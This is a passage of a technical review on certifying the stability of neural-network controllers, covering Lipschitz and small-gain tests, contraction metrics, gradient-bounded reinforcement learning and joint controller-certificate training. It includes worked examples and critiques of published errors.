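For the deep network, Fazlyab and colleagues split the layers into groups of five, bounded the Lipschitz constant of each group, and multiplied the bounds. This loses some accuracy wherever two groups meet.

They judge how tight a bound is by comparing it with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they call a lower bound on L. This norm is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if some input puts every neuron at slope 1, as zero does for a tanh network without biases. For f(x) = max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0), which equals x, the product of the matrices is 2 although L is 1. Sampling pairs of inputs always gives a valid lower bound.

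Restricting the inputs to a region can reduce L further, because it narrows the slope bounds. In *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab compute Lipschitz bounds for a classifier of handwritten digits and get 6.75 in a neighbourhood of one image and 14.38 over all inputs. A small-gain proof that uses a local bound must also show that the state stays inside the region. Without a disturbance, the energy inequality implies that ‖x(k)‖ never exceeds β‖x(0)‖/(1 − γL), so the state stays inside if ‖x(0)‖ is small enough.

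### Convergence of any two trajectories

A Lipschitz constant compares two arbitrary inputs, so the small-gain proof works for two arbitrary trajectories as well. Let x and y be trajectories of the same loop under the same external input, and let Δ = x − y. For a linear plant the external input cancels:

Δ(k+1) = A Δ(k) + B (π(x(k)) − π(y(k)))

The norm of the last bracket is at most L‖Δ(k)‖. If γL < 1, the proof above, applied to Δ, shows that Δ converges to zero. The assumption π(0) = 0 is no longer necessary, so the network's biases can be arbitrary.

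For a constant input d, the small-gain condition γL < 1 guarantees an equilibrium, which convergence of all pairs of trajectories does not guarantee by itself. An equilibrium solves x = (I − A)⁻¹B(π(x) + d). The matrix (I − A)⁻¹B gives the plant's steady-state response to constant inputs, so its norm is at most γ. The right side therefore changes by at most γL times any change in x. Since γL < 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that the equation has exactly one solution.

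Incremental QCs give the same kind of guarantee without discarding the sign. Subtracting the network's equations for the two trajectories cancels the biases and leaves equations of the same form as those for deviations from equilibrium, with y in place of xₑ. The decrease LMI for a certified region therefore still applies once slope limits replace the sector limits. Replacing the lone −P in the LMI with −ρP, for some ρ below 1, also gives a rate. A solution then proves that ΔᵀPΔ at each step is at most ρ times its value at the previous step.

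For x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) − 0.7 tanh(x(k)) + d(k), let Δw be the difference between the two values of tanh. With P = 1, ρ = 0.64 and the slope constraint weighted by 1.12,

(0.8Δ − 0.7Δw)² − 0.64Δ² + 1.12Δw(Δ − Δw) = −0.63Δw²

So the distance between any two trajectories shrinks by at least 20% per step, whatever d is. If d is constant at 1, all trajectories settle at 1.72. If d repeats every ten steps, they all approach the same trajectory, which also repeats every ten steps. A certificate around zero with d = 0 does not cover either case.

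Hashemi and colleagues generalize the step from properties of individual neurons to a property of the whole network. Their LMI certifies a chosen quadratic inequality between changes in the network's input and output, such as a Lipschitz bound. For stability, they derive the inequality from the plant's decrease condition. The printed inequality has PB and BᵀP in the off-diagonal blocks, but these should be AᵀPB and BᵀPA.

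The analysis compares trajectories only with the equilibrium. In the experiment, a ReLU network with two layers of 32 neurons, trained on 6,284 sampled states, imitates a model predictive controller for an unstable plant with two states. The LMI has a solution for states within 0.669 of zero in each coordinate, and the largest suitable ellipsoid in that box is invariant. V only has to be non-increasing, so the result shows that trajectories stay in the ellipsoid but does not show that they converge. Proving that all pairs of trajectories converge to each other requires the strict version of this condition, with slope bounds that hold wherever both trajectories go.

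That stronger guarantee usually covers a smaller region. The loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.7 tanh(x(k)) converges to zero from every initial state within 3.49 of zero. But two nearby states move closer together in one step only where the slope of tanh exceeds 2/7, which is within 1.24 of zero. The states 2.0 and 2.1 move to 1.725 and 1.841, so the distance between them grows from 0.100 to 0.116 even though both converge to zero.

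### Distances that depend on the state

Measuring distance differently can fix this, for example by multiplying the length of a small difference at x by 1 + x². The distance between 2.0 and 2.1 is then 0.520, and it falls to 0.483 after one step. With this weight, all pairs of states within about 2.3 of zero get closer together, which is nearly twice the range for the plain distance.

Contraction theory generalizes the idea. A metric M(x) is a positive definite matrix that varies with the state, and the distance between two states is the length of the shortest path between them, measured with M along the way. For a continuous-time loop whose right side has the Jacobian J(x), the condition is

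MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM ≤ 0

where Ṁ is the rate of change of M along the motion. If it holds on a region, distances shrink at least as fast as e^(−ct) while the shortest path between the trajectories stays inside. The plant can be nonlinear, because J already includes its derivatives.

The inequality is hard to verify because it has to hold at infinitely many states. Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, uses networks for both the controller and the metric, and bounds every entry of the left side over a box of states by interval propagation. Small boxes keep these intervals narrow. He builds one matrix from the upper bounds on the diagonal and the largest absolute values off the diagonal. If this matrix has no positive eigenvalue, the inequality holds on the whole box. For an inverted pendulum, starting with 256 boxes, he certified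 all angles within 160 degrees of upright and all speeds up to 5.33 rad/s. The torque limit was generous, at four times the largest torque that gravity exerts. Davydov gives the analysis for c = 0, which shows only that distances don't grow, and notes that it also works for positive c.

Taking absolute values loses information. The 3 × 3 matrix with every entry equal to −1 is negative semidefinite, but changing its off-diagonal entries to +1 gives it an eigenvalue of 1. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) replaces this test with an exact one. To find the worst matrix whose entries lie in given intervals, it is enough to check one matrix for each sign pattern of an n-dimensional vector. With n = 10 states, this means checking 1,024 matrices, whereas checking every combination of interval endpoints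 would mean more than 10³⁰.

They also rearrange the inequality before bounding it. With M = ΘᵀΘ, the left side is the sum of a matrix G and its transpose. The two forms are equivalent at a single state, but G has fewer repeated terms, and interval arithmetic treats each repetition as a separate unknown. In a scalar example, interval arithmetic gives the range [−5.75, 1.5] for the original expression, which does not prove contraction, and [−5, 0] for the rearranged one, which does.

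If the metric meets a further condition, the trained network π can also track a planned trajectory x′ with planned commands u′:

u = π(x) − π(x′) + u′

This controller reduces to u′ on the planned trajectory, and everywhere else the loop contracts towards that trajectory. For a plant whose inputs act directly on some of the states, the condition holds if M does not depend on those states. Earlier controllers of this type had to search for a shortest path during operation, whereas this one evaluates the network only twice.

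Harapanahalli and colleagues tested the method on a quadrotor model with ten states. The controller and metric networks each have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card. The trained networks were certified to give contraction at the rate c = 0.1, which halves the distance about every 7 seconds, for positions within 10 of the origin, speeds within 5, and roll and pitch within 22.5 degrees.

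The guarantee for an actual flight covers far fewer states than the region suggests. The certificate does not ensure that the quadrotor stays inside the region, and some of the 100 simulated trajectories left it before returning. Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition based on the largest ball around the planned trajectory that fits in the region. For hovering at the centre, the limits on roll and pitch restrict that ball to a radius of 0.39. The metric allows ordinary distance to grow by a factor of up to √50 before it shrinks, so the condition requires the starting state to be within 0.39/√50 = 0.056 of hover. If positions are in metres, that is less than 6 cm. A computation with the metric itself might certify more states, but it would require searching for shortest paths. The method also places no limit on the commands and assumes that the controller acts continuously.

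### Choosing between one number and a full analysis

The contraction test needs the network's weights. Its number of sign patterns doubles with each added state, so it suits small plants that must follow many different trajectories. For a very large network, the small-gain test with a Lipschitz bound from a product of norms or LipSDP-Layer may be the only computation that finishes.

The small-gain test is also convenient when the controller changes often, because the plant's gain stays the same and each update requires only a new bound on L. An update that fails the test may still be safe, and the analyst can then run a more detailed test on that version alone.

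If a supplier does not disclose the network's weights, testing from outside can't establish the bound, because sampled pairs of inputs give only a lower bound on L. The supplier can compute and guarantee L instead. Alternatively, the proof of convergence to zero needs only ‖u‖ ≤ L‖x‖, which a few lines of code between the network and the actuator can enforce by scaling down any command that exceeds this limit. For the plant x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + u(k) with a limit of 0.19|x|, the state shrinks by at least 1% per step, whatever the network does. Such a tight limit leaves the network little influence. Limiting the difference between the network's command and that of a trusted linear controller gives the network more influence, and also works for unstable plants if the actuator does not saturate.

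## Keeping a reinforcement learning policy within certified gradient bounds

Reinforcement learning keeps changing a network's weights, so a certificate for particular weights no longer applies after the next update. If the network is already controlling the plant, a bad update can also destabilize the loop during training. One remedy is to certify a whole set of controllers beforehand and restrict learning to that set. The earliest methods certified a set of allowed weights, whereas Jin and Lavaei certify a set of policies, the functions from state to command that networks compute.

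### Safe boxes for the weights

*Robust reinforcement learning control* (Kretchmar, Young and colleagues, 2001) treats the network's nonlinearity and the changes in its weights as uncertainties. Kretchmar (2000) describes the method in detail in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*. The network has one hidden layer of tanh neurons and runs in parallel with a conventional controller that already stabilizes the plant. A critic estimates how good each command is. It guides the weight updates but sends nothing to the plant, so the stability analysis can leave it out.

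One IQC describes each tanh by its slope limits of 0 and 1. Another describes each weight, provided that the weight stays within a certain distance of its starting value and doesn't change too fast. The procedure then alternates between testing and learning:

1. Give every weight a relative tolerance. With a tolerance of 20%, for example, a weight of 0.5 may move between 0.4 and 0.6. Run the stability test, and enlarge or shrink all tolerances by a common factor until they are as large as the test allows.
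2. Train until an update would push some weight out of its interval. Discard that update and return to step 1, with the current weights as the new centres.

The output weights start small, so the network barely affects the loop and the first test usually succeeds. Because the tolerances are relative, a weight close to zero can change only slightly, and no weight can change sign unless its tolerance exceeds 100%.

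*Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*, by Anderson, Young and colleagues, simulates a distillation column whose behaviour differs from the design model. The summed squared error was 0.646 with a controller designed for the model alone, 0.286 with a robust controller, and 0.243 when the network learned alongside the robust controller. Most of the improvement came from the robust design, and learning reduced the remaining error by 15%. Learning without the stability test eventually performed just as well, but the loop went through unstable periods while learning.

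The method is practical only for small networks because the test includes every weight as a separate uncertainty. The 64-neuron pendulum network from earlier sections has 1,120 weights, so the test would need 1,120 uncertainties on top of the 64 for the neurons. The test would also have to run many times, both to find each box and whenever training reached the edge of one. Later work kept the same approach. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Anderson, Young and colleagues, 2007) applied it to networks with internal memory, and Wang (2015) still computed a safe range for the adjustable parameters.

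### Limits on the policy instead of the weights

Jin and Lavaei certify every policy whose partial derivatives stay within stated limits:

aᵢⱼ ≤ ∂πᵢ/∂xⱼ ≤ bᵢⱼ

for each command i, each state variable j and every state. The limits can differ from entry to entry. In their example, a function has the two outputs tanh(0.5x₁) − cx₁ and sin x₂, where c is unknown but at most 0.1 in size. A Lipschitz constant of 1 is the smallest that covers it. The individual limits are more informative, because they restrict the first output's slope to between −0.1 and 0.6 and show that neither output depends on the other variable.

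To turn the limits into a quadratic constraint, move from the origin to x by changing one coordinate at a time. Let qᵢⱼ be the change in command i when coordinate j goes from 0 to xⱼ. By the mean value theorem, qᵢⱼ lies between aᵢⱼxⱼ and bᵢⱼxⱼ, so

(qᵢⱼ − aᵢⱼxⱼ)(bᵢⱼxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) ≥ 0

If π(0) = 0, the changes for command i add up to the whole command. This is a sector constraint with one multiplier for each pair of command and state variable. The pendulum policy has two state variables and one command, so it needs two multipliers, however large its network is.

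Anyone implementing the constraint should start from this product, because the matrix that Jin and Lavaei print for it reverses the sign of the terms in qᵢⱼxⱼ, contradicting their derivation. The error is harmless when the limits are symmetric about zero, because those terms then vanish. With one-sided limits, the printed matrix would certify policies of the wrong sign.

### The semidefinite program for the L2 gain

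The plant is in continuous time, and during training it receives u = π(x) + e. The signal e is exploration, the random deviation by which the learning algorithm tries out new commands. The SDP looks for a positive semidefinite P, multipliers λᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and a number γ such that V = xᵀPx satisfies

dV/dt + Σ λᵢⱼ(qᵢⱼ − aᵢⱼxⱼ)(bᵢⱼxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) ≤ γ‖e‖² − ‖x‖²/γ

The sum is never negative, so the inequality also holds without it. Integrating over time from rest shows that the L2 gain from e to x is at most γ.

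Jin and Lavaei fix γ, solve the resulting LMI, and increase γ step by step until a solution exists. A single SDP can replace this search. Multiplying the inequality by γ makes it linear in γP, the scaled multipliers and γ², so the solver can minimize γ² directly.

Take the plant dx/dt = −x + u, with policies whose slope lies between −3 and 0.5. Writing q for the policy's command gives

d(2x²)/dt + (8/7)(q + 3x)(0.5x − q) + x² − 4e² = −(2/7)(x − 2q)² − (x − 2e)²

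The right side is never positive, so the L2 gain is at most 2. The policy 0.5x attains this gain, so the bound is exact. For this plant, the small-gain theorem applies only to policies with Lipschitz constants below 1, so it does not cover the policy −3x, which brings the state back to zero four times as fast as the plant does on its own.

The proof does not use the network's weights, and the constraint holds separately at each instant. A learning algorithm can therefore change the policy at any time and by any amount within the gradient bounds, whereas the earlier IQC for the weights also restricted how fast they changed. However, every policy must satisfy π(0) = 0, and a bias update can violate this condition. Using π(x) − π(0) as the command enforces it and leaves the derivatives unchanged.

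Like the small-gain test, the theorem requires the plant to be stable without the policy, either on its own or with a linear controller. If the plant also has a nonlinear or uncertain part, the SDP also includes an IQC for that part.

### What the necessity theorem proves

Jin and Lavaei also prove a converse for linear plants, but it applies to a surrogate system in which the policy is replaced by separate components, one for each qᵢⱼ, that only have to respect the sector limits. If the surrogate loop is stable for all such components, the SDP has a solution. So if the SDP has no solution, some choice of components destabilizes the loop, but these components need not come from any policy within the limits. In the proof, they can depend on whole signals over time, while a policy's output depends only on the current state.

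A mass on a damped spring shows the difference. Its position x obeys

ẍ = −x − ẋ + u

where u is a policy that reads only the position and has a slope between −k and 0. Such a policy makes the spring stiffer, so if it doesn't change over time, the mass settles for every k. The SDP has a solution only for k < 3. At k = 3, the surrogate's components include one with memory that responds to an oscillation at √2 radians per second with the force −x + ẋ. This force cancels the damping, and the oscillation never dies out.

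This caution is partly justified, because the certificate also has to cover policies that change. Suppose k = 6, and the slope switches to −6 whenever the mass moves towards the centre and back to 0 whenever it moves away. Each swing is then about 3% larger than the last. Ordinary training wouldn't switch the slope in step with the motion, but the certificate has to hold no matter when updates occur.

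### Enforcing the limits during training

Jin and Lavaei train their policies with trust region policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the distribution of commands. Many small updates can still produce a very steep policy, so Jin and Lavaei add two penalties. The first penalizes the difference between the previous command and the policy's next one, and the second penalizes the policy's gradient along the simulated trajectories. As printed, the second penalty uses the derivative with respect to the policy's weights, but the explanation and the certificate both require the derivative with respect to the state. A coefficient keeps each penalty at about 1% to 5% of the main objective.

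Penalties only discourage steep policies, and they act only at the states that training visits. Hard thresholding enforces a limit. If the network's Lipschitz constant l exceeds the certified value l°, the algorithm multiplies each of the n weight matrices by

(l°/l)^(1/n)

If a network has three weight matrices and a product bound of 8, as in the previous section, halving each matrix lowers the bound to meet a certified value of 1. The guarantee holds only if l is an upper bound like this one, not an estimate from sampled states.

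### Flight formation and a power grid

The first experiment simulates four aircraft that must line up set distances apart. Each aircraft has its own policy, which takes as input only the distances to its neighbours. The second uses a model of the New England power grid with 39 buses (connection points), where each generator adjusts its mechanical power to restore the grid's frequency after a disturbance. Generators share measurements only with designated partners. In both cases, an existing linear controller stabilizes the system and the policies improve on it.

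Jin and Lavaei computed the largest Lipschitz constant they could certify under increasingly detailed descriptions of the policies, and then compared the cost of a typical run with and without learning:

| | Flight formation | Power grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certified constant, no further information | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| With the measurements each policy receives | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| With one-sided limits on the derivatives as well | 2.5 | 1.1 |
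| Cost, linear controller alone | 58.3 | 50.8 |
| Cost, with learned policies | 41.0 | 23.9 |

Both examples gain 50% from the restriction on measurements, although the text describes the step from 0.4 to 0.6 as a doubling. The restriction is reliable because a policy that isn't wired to receive a measurement has a derivative of exactly zero with respect to that measurement.

In the power grid, the policies trained without gradient limits at first performed slightly better than those trained with them. After about 500 iterations their performance began to deteriorate, and they eventually lost all their gains while their Lipschitz constants kept growing. The policies trained with limits improved substantially and did not collapse. This suggests that the limits help learning, but it doesn't test the certificate, because a policy can exceed the certified bound and still be stable.

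The costs come from one illustrative run per experiment, so they don't show the average improvement. The only comparison is with the linear controller that the policies were added to, and a better linear controller might have achieved part of the improvement.

### An error in the flight model

The certified values for the aircraft probably belong to a different model from the one in the equations of motion. An aircraft's roll angle θ obeys

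θ̈ = (sin θ + v)/δ, with δ = 0.1

where v is its total command. After linearization, the remainder is (sin θ − θ)/δ, but Jin and Lavaei print it without the division by δ, which makes it ten times too small.

For angles up to 90 degrees, the analysis allows any remainder whose slope before division by δ lies between −1 and 0, including −θ. Once the missing factor is restored, −θ completely cancels the linearized effect of the roll angle. The loop then has an eigenvalue at zero for every linear controller, so no certificate based on this slope range can exist. The values 0.8, 1.2 and 2.5 must therefore depend on the smaller remainder or on further information about the sine. A narrower range of angles would exclude −θ, but the certified constants would need to be recomputed.

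### One-sided limits have to hold everywhere

The largest certified constants depend on derivative limits that Jin and Lavaei set from observations during training. If a derivative had been positive in recent iterations, they set its limits to −0.1l and l, where l is the Lipschitz constant under test. But the theorem needs these limits to hold at every state, and past derivatives cover only the states and policies visited in training. Hard thresholding doesn't guarantee the limits, because shrinking the weights restricts the size of a derivative but not its sign.

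For a network with one hidden layer, the weights give limits that hold everywhere. Let Wₖⱼ be the weight from input j to neuron k, and Vᵢₖ the weight from neuron k to command i. Then

∂πᵢ/∂xⱼ = Σₖ Vᵢₖ sₖ Wₖⱼ

where the slope sₖ of each activation lies between 0 and 1. The negative products VᵢₖWₖⱼ add up to a lower limit and the positive ones to an upper limit. With products of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.1, the derivative always lies between −0.1 and 0.9. A learning algorithm can compute these sums after each update and reject the update if a limit fails. For deeper networks, interval arithmetic gives similar but looser limits.

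The flight policies may not need the one-sided limits. Their Lipschitz constant stayed below 1.2 throughout training, so the certificate based on wiring alone would cover them if the model were correct. It is less clear whether the power grid policies need the limits. Their plotted derivatives lie between −0.1 and 1 or between −1 and 0.1, and if any exceeds 0.6 in magnitude, the certificate depends on the signs.

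### The angle limits are assumed

The aircraft certificate also assumes that the roll angle stays within 90 degrees, and the generator certificate assumes that the angle between the voltages of connected generators stays within 60 degrees. Outside these ranges, the bounds on the sine terms fail. Jin and Lavaei don't show that the loops stay within these ranges, and a bound on the L2 gain doesn't imply it, because a signal with little energy can still have a high, brief peak.

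The inequality behind the gain bound can supply the missing proof if exploration has a maximum size. In the scalar example, it gives

d(2x²)/dt ≤ 4e² − x²

Suppose the limits on the policy hold only for |x| ≤ 1. If the exploration signal never exceeds 0.5 in size, the right side is at most 1 − x², which is zero at the edge of the interval, so a state that starts inside can't leave. With several state variables, the analyst needs an ellipsoid V ≤ c that lies within the angle limits and contains every state with ‖x‖ ≤ γē, where ē is the largest exploration signal. V can't increase on the boundary of this ellipsoid, so no trajectory leaves it. For an IQC with memory, the proof has to use accumulated energy instead, as in the robust certificates.

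The exploration in these experiments is unbounded because the commands follow a normal distribution, so a long enough training run would produce a deviation above any given limit. Truncating the distribution at ē solves this and does little harm to learning, as long as ē is several standard deviations.

### Later methods that limit the policy

Takase and colleagues (2020) enforce the small-gain condition during training by rescaling each layer's weight matrix (spectral normalization). This requires no SDP, but it doesn't use the signs of the derivatives or the pattern of measurements. Using both roughly tripled the certified constants in Jin and Lavaei's experiments.

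The Lipschitz test by Wang and colleagues (2026) also relies on a single number for the whole network, but its guarantee covers pairs of trajectories under the same policy, so it would still hold after an update that moved the equilibrium. Partial derivative limits are a middle option between these tests and a full analysis of the weights. They are most useful when the plant has few inputs and outputs and the engineer knows in which direction each command should respond.

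## Training controllers together with their certificates

The engineer can recompute the certificate whenever the weights change, so that the permitted set of policies moves with the current policy, instead of certifying one set before training. The solver then has to search for the weights, P and the multipliers together, which can't be done directly with the decrease LMI.

### Why the LMI stops being convex

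When the weights are unknown, the decrease condition contains products such as N_uwᵀBᵀPBN_uw and is no longer an LMI. The set of stabilizing weights is itself nonconvex, even for linear controllers. For example, for the plant x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k) with two states and two commands, the controllers u = (4x₂, 0) and u = (0, 4x₁) are both stabilizing. Their average, u = (2x₂, 2x₁), maps the state (1, 1) to (2.5, 2.5), so the closed loop is unstable.

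Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, start by rescaling every neuron. For a neuron with sector [α, β] around zero, they replace the output w by

z = (2w − (α + β)v) / (β − α)

The sector bound then becomes |z| ≤ |v|, and the loop takes the form

(x(k+1), v(k)) = T (x(k), z(k))

where T contains the plant and the rescaled weights. With D as the block-diagonal matrix of P and diag(λ), the decrease condition is TᵀDT − D < 0, which has the same form as the condition for a linear loop. A Schur complement turns it into the requirement that the matrix with block rows [D, Tᵀ] and [T, D⁻¹] be positive definite. The weights now enter linearly, but both D and its inverse appear, and one of them has to go.

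### Imitating an expert

Yin and colleagues remove D by multiplying the inequality on the left and right by Q = D⁻¹. The result contains only Q and L = ÑQ and is linear in both, where Ñ holds the rescaled weights. The solver can therefore find a controller and its certificate together, and the rescaled weights are then Ñ = LQ⁻¹.

The training loss, however, depends on the original weights N. It measures how far the network's commands are from those of an expert, such as a model predictive controller. The method therefore alternates between two problems, using an algorithm called ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers):

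1. Hold Q and L fixed, and train N by gradient descent on the imitation loss plus a penalty on the mismatch between ÑQ and L.
2. Hold N fixed, and solve an SDP for the Q and L that satisfy the LMIs, keep the mismatch small and make the certified ellipsoid large.
3. Add the remaining mismatch to a running correction term and repeat until it is small enough.

*On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies* (2021) points out that every step is convex for linear policies, but that gradient descent solves the first step only approximately when the policy is a neural network. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* applies the same alternating method to power grids.

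Yin and colleagues tested the method on a linearized pendulum and a car, using controllers with two layers of 10 tanh neurons, and on a scale-model aircraft, using two layers of 16. For the aircraft, the certified ellipsoid was larger than that of the linear expert the network imitated. A weight in the objective sets the balance between region size and imitation accuracy. For the car, raising this weight fivefold increased det P⁻¹ from 543 to 663, which makes the region about 10% larger, but it also moved the simulated commands further from the expert's. The algorithm stopped after 16 to 20 iterations, but they report no training times. Simulating 500 steps took about 0.01 seconds with the trained network and 0.38 seconds with the predictive controller.

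When the algorithm stopped, the norm of Ñ − LQ⁻¹ was still 0.17 for the pendulum and 0.14 and 0.08 for the two car controllers. The certificate applies to LQ⁻¹, not to the trained weights, so strictly speaking the trained networks have no certificate yet. Solving the ordinary analysis LMIs once with the final weights fixed would remedy this and takes little computation.

### A projection after every reward step

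If a reinforcement learning policy is already controlling the plant during training, every update needs a certificate. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that alternates between a gradient step that increases the reward and a semidefinite program that moves the weights back into a certified set. The controllers' hidden state lets them estimate unmeasured quantities, such as a pendulum's speed, from successive measurements.

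The controllers also contain a linear path from the measurements and the hidden state to the command. This makes the global sector [0, 1] usable even when the plant is unstable, because the linear controller that remains when the neurons all output zero can stabilize the plant by itself. The resulting guarantee holds for every starting state, provided that the actuator doesn't saturate.

Gu and colleagues keep the weights and Q as unknowns and replace D by a lower bound that is linear in Q. For a single number q > 0 and any guess p̄,

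1/q ≥ 2p̄ − p̄²q

because (1 − p̄q)² is never negative. The right side is the tangent to 1/q at q = 1/p̄. The matrix version is D ≥ 2D̄ − D̄QD̄, where D̄ comes from the previous certificate.

One projection step starts from the weights θ′ that the gradient step proposes and the previous P̄ and Λ̄. Write ζ for the states of plant and controller together, so that ζ(k+1) = Fζ(k) + Gz(k) and v(k) = Hζ(k). The matrices F, G and H are linear in the rescaled weights θ. The SDP minimizes

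‖Q₁ − P̄⁻¹‖² + ‖Q₂ − Λ̄⁻¹‖² + ‖θ − θ′‖²

over θ, Q₁ and a diagonal Q₂, both positive definite, subject to the matrix with the block rows

[ρ²(2P̄ − P̄Q₁P̄), 0, Fᵀ, Hᵀ]

[0, 2Λ̄ − Λ̄Q₂Λ̄, Gᵀ, 0]

[F, G, Q₁, 0]

[H, 0, 0, Q₂]

being positive semidefinite. The state then shrinks at least as fast as a constant times ρᵏ. The next step uses P̄ = Q₁⁻¹ and Λ̄ = Q₂⁻¹. Since the tangent is exact at the previous certificate, the previous controller always satisfies the new constraint, so the SDP never runs out of solutions.

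The toy plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) with the controller u = −ax − b tanh(x) shows what the step does. After rescaling, z = 2 tanh(x) − x and

x(k+1) = gx(k) − hz(k), with g = 1.2 − a − b/2 and h = b/2

For ρ = 0.9, a certificate exists exactly when |g| + |h| ≤ 0.9. Suppose the gradient step produces u = 0.2x − 1.6 tanh(x), for which g = 0.6 and h = 0.8. This loop diverges from x = 5. The nearest certifiable pair, at a distance of 0.35, is g = 0.35 and h = 0.55, which gives the controller u = −0.3x − 1.1 tanh(x).

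If the certificate were fixed at P = 1 and λ = 0.2, only the pairs inside the ellipse g²/0.61 + h²/0.2 ≤ 1 would pass. The pair nearest the proposal would be g = 0.435 and h = 0.371, at a distance of 0.46. The SDP allows the certificate to change but penalizes the change, so the distance from its result to the proposal is between 0.35 and 0.46. Later steps can use the updated certificate to get closer.

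Gu and colleagues compared projected training with ordinary policy gradient on six plants, including a cart-pole, a car and the New England power grid, with three runs each. The projected controllers converged in all the plotted trajectories. The ordinary ones diverged from some starting states on every plant except the car, which is stable without control. But the comparison favors projected training, which uses a model of the plant and starts from a P computed by classical linear design. The baseline had neither. On three of the plants the projected method reached its best reward after a single step, which suggests that much of its performance came from the model and the starting point.

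### Guaranteeing a gain or a margin

Because stability alone may not be enough, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, enforce dissipativity, and with it an L2 gain bound, for plants with uncertain parts. They use a change of variables from linear control design to obtain a new LMI. For a fixed description of the uncertainty, this LMI has a solution exactly when some controller with as many hidden states as the plant passes the original dissipativity test with positive definite P and Λ.

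Their algorithm also avoids unnecessary projections. After each reward step, it runs the ordinary analysis on the proposed weights and keeps them if they pass. Otherwise, it finds the nearest certified point in the new variables. It then looks for a better-conditioned point that is at most, say, 10% further away, because converting back to weights involves matrix inverses that can magnify rounding errors. Finally, it takes P and Λ from that point and changes the proposed weights as little as possible so that P and Λ certify them, as in the projection onto the ellipse above.

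One test plant was a pendulum whose controller measured only the angle and was rewarded for using little torque. The certified controller had two hidden states and 16 tanh neurons. After about six million simulated steps, its reward was roughly the same as that of uncertified networks of similar size and higher than that of a certified linear controller. However, the certificate doesn't fully cover the simulated pendulum. Its sector bound on the sine holds only for angles up to 180 degrees, no condition guarantees that the angle stays in that range, and the analysis omits the simulation's torque limit of 2 N·m.

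Aviation rules often specify robustness as gain and phase margins, which measure how much the actuator's gain or phase can change before the loop becomes unstable. In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) train controllers for a disk margin, which allows both to change at once. The margin they chose guarantees stability if the actuator delivers between 70% and 143% of the command (±3 dB), shifts its phase by up to 20 degrees, or does a limited amount of both.

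They tested the method on a cart carrying a flexible rod, with rewards for a small state and a small force. The rewards, out of a possible 4,000, show what the margin costs:

| Controller | Guaranteed margin | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, two states | yes | about 1,500 |
| Recurrent network, two states and 16 neurons | yes | about 2,250 |
| Same network, unconstrained | no | about 3,000 |
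| Feedforward network, two layers of 19 neurons | no | about 3,000 |

The certified network's reward is a quarter lower than that of the unconstrained networks, and halfway between theirs and the linear controller's. The constraint may not explain the whole loss, because Junnarkar and colleagues halved the certified network's learning rate to keep its training stable. In the dissipativity paper, a network of the same size on the same cart, with a guaranteed L2 gain of at most 0.99, performed nearly as well as its unconstrained counterpart. A demanding guarantee can therefore reduce performance much more than a mild one. Neither paper reports how long training took.

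The margin applies to a simplified model with a rigid rod, while training used the flexible one. In the flexible model, a sudden push on the cart first accelerates the tip backwards, whatever the stiffness, while in the rigid model the tip moves forwards. No response in the disk reverses the sign of the command, so the margin doesn't cover this difference or prove that the flexible loop is stable. In the dissipativity paper, Junnarkar and colleagues handle this better by adding an uncertain block to the rigid model and sizing the block to include the flexible one.

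### Networks that are certified for every parameter value

A suitable formula for the weights makes projection unnecessary. In the toy loop, let p and q be any two numbers and set

g = 0.9p / (1 + |p| + |q|), h = 0.9q / (1 + |p| + |q|)

Then |g| + |h| is always below 0.9. Ordinary gradient descent can change p and q freely, and every controller it produces has a certificate. Revay, Wang and Manchester's recurrent equilibrium networks apply this idea to whole networks with memory. Their formulas construct the weights from free matrices so that an LMI for incremental stability always holds.

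This makes the network stable on its own, but a stable network can still destabilize a plant. The Youla parametrization, a classical result for linear plants, solves this by choosing what the network receives as input. Suppose the toy plant has a disturbance d and the controller u = −0.7x + v, where v is the network's output. Instead of the state, the network receives the prediction error

e(k) = x(k) − 1.2x(k−1) − u(k−1) = d(k−1)

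This error depends only on the disturbance, so no feedback passes through the network, and any stable network keeps the loop stable. Wang, Barbara, Revay and Manchester (2023) combined this structure with recurrent equilibrium networks for partially observed linear plants. Junnarkar and colleagues note that unconstrained gradient descent can train such controllers directly.

The argument depends on an accurate model. If the plant's true growth factor is 1.25 instead of 1.2, the error becomes 0.05x(k−1) + d(k−1), so feedback reaches the network. This loop is still stable by the small-gain theorem if the network's gain is below 9. Training with a projection avoids this separate argument because the SDP can include the model error from the start.

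### When the networks are in the plant model

Engineers also use networks to model plants. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* keeps such networks fixed and designs a controller for them. The plant contains products of state and command, which a sector bound on a single signal cannot describe. The method treats the state in each product as an unknown gain, which is bounded because the certificate keeps the state in a given region. Solving one SDP yields both the controller's gains and an ellipsoid, without training. To compute a command, the controller must solve an equation that includes the plant model's neurons.

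The example has four states, two commands and two ReLU networks with two layers of 10 neurons. The paper plots trajectories for its controller and for one that ignores the networks, but doesn't compare their computing times. The reported size of the certified region can't be right. The ellipsoid should lie within 0.08 of the origin, which limits the sum of its squared semi-axes to 4 × 0.08² = 0.0256, but the paper gives 0.1959.

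### Joint training with bound propagation

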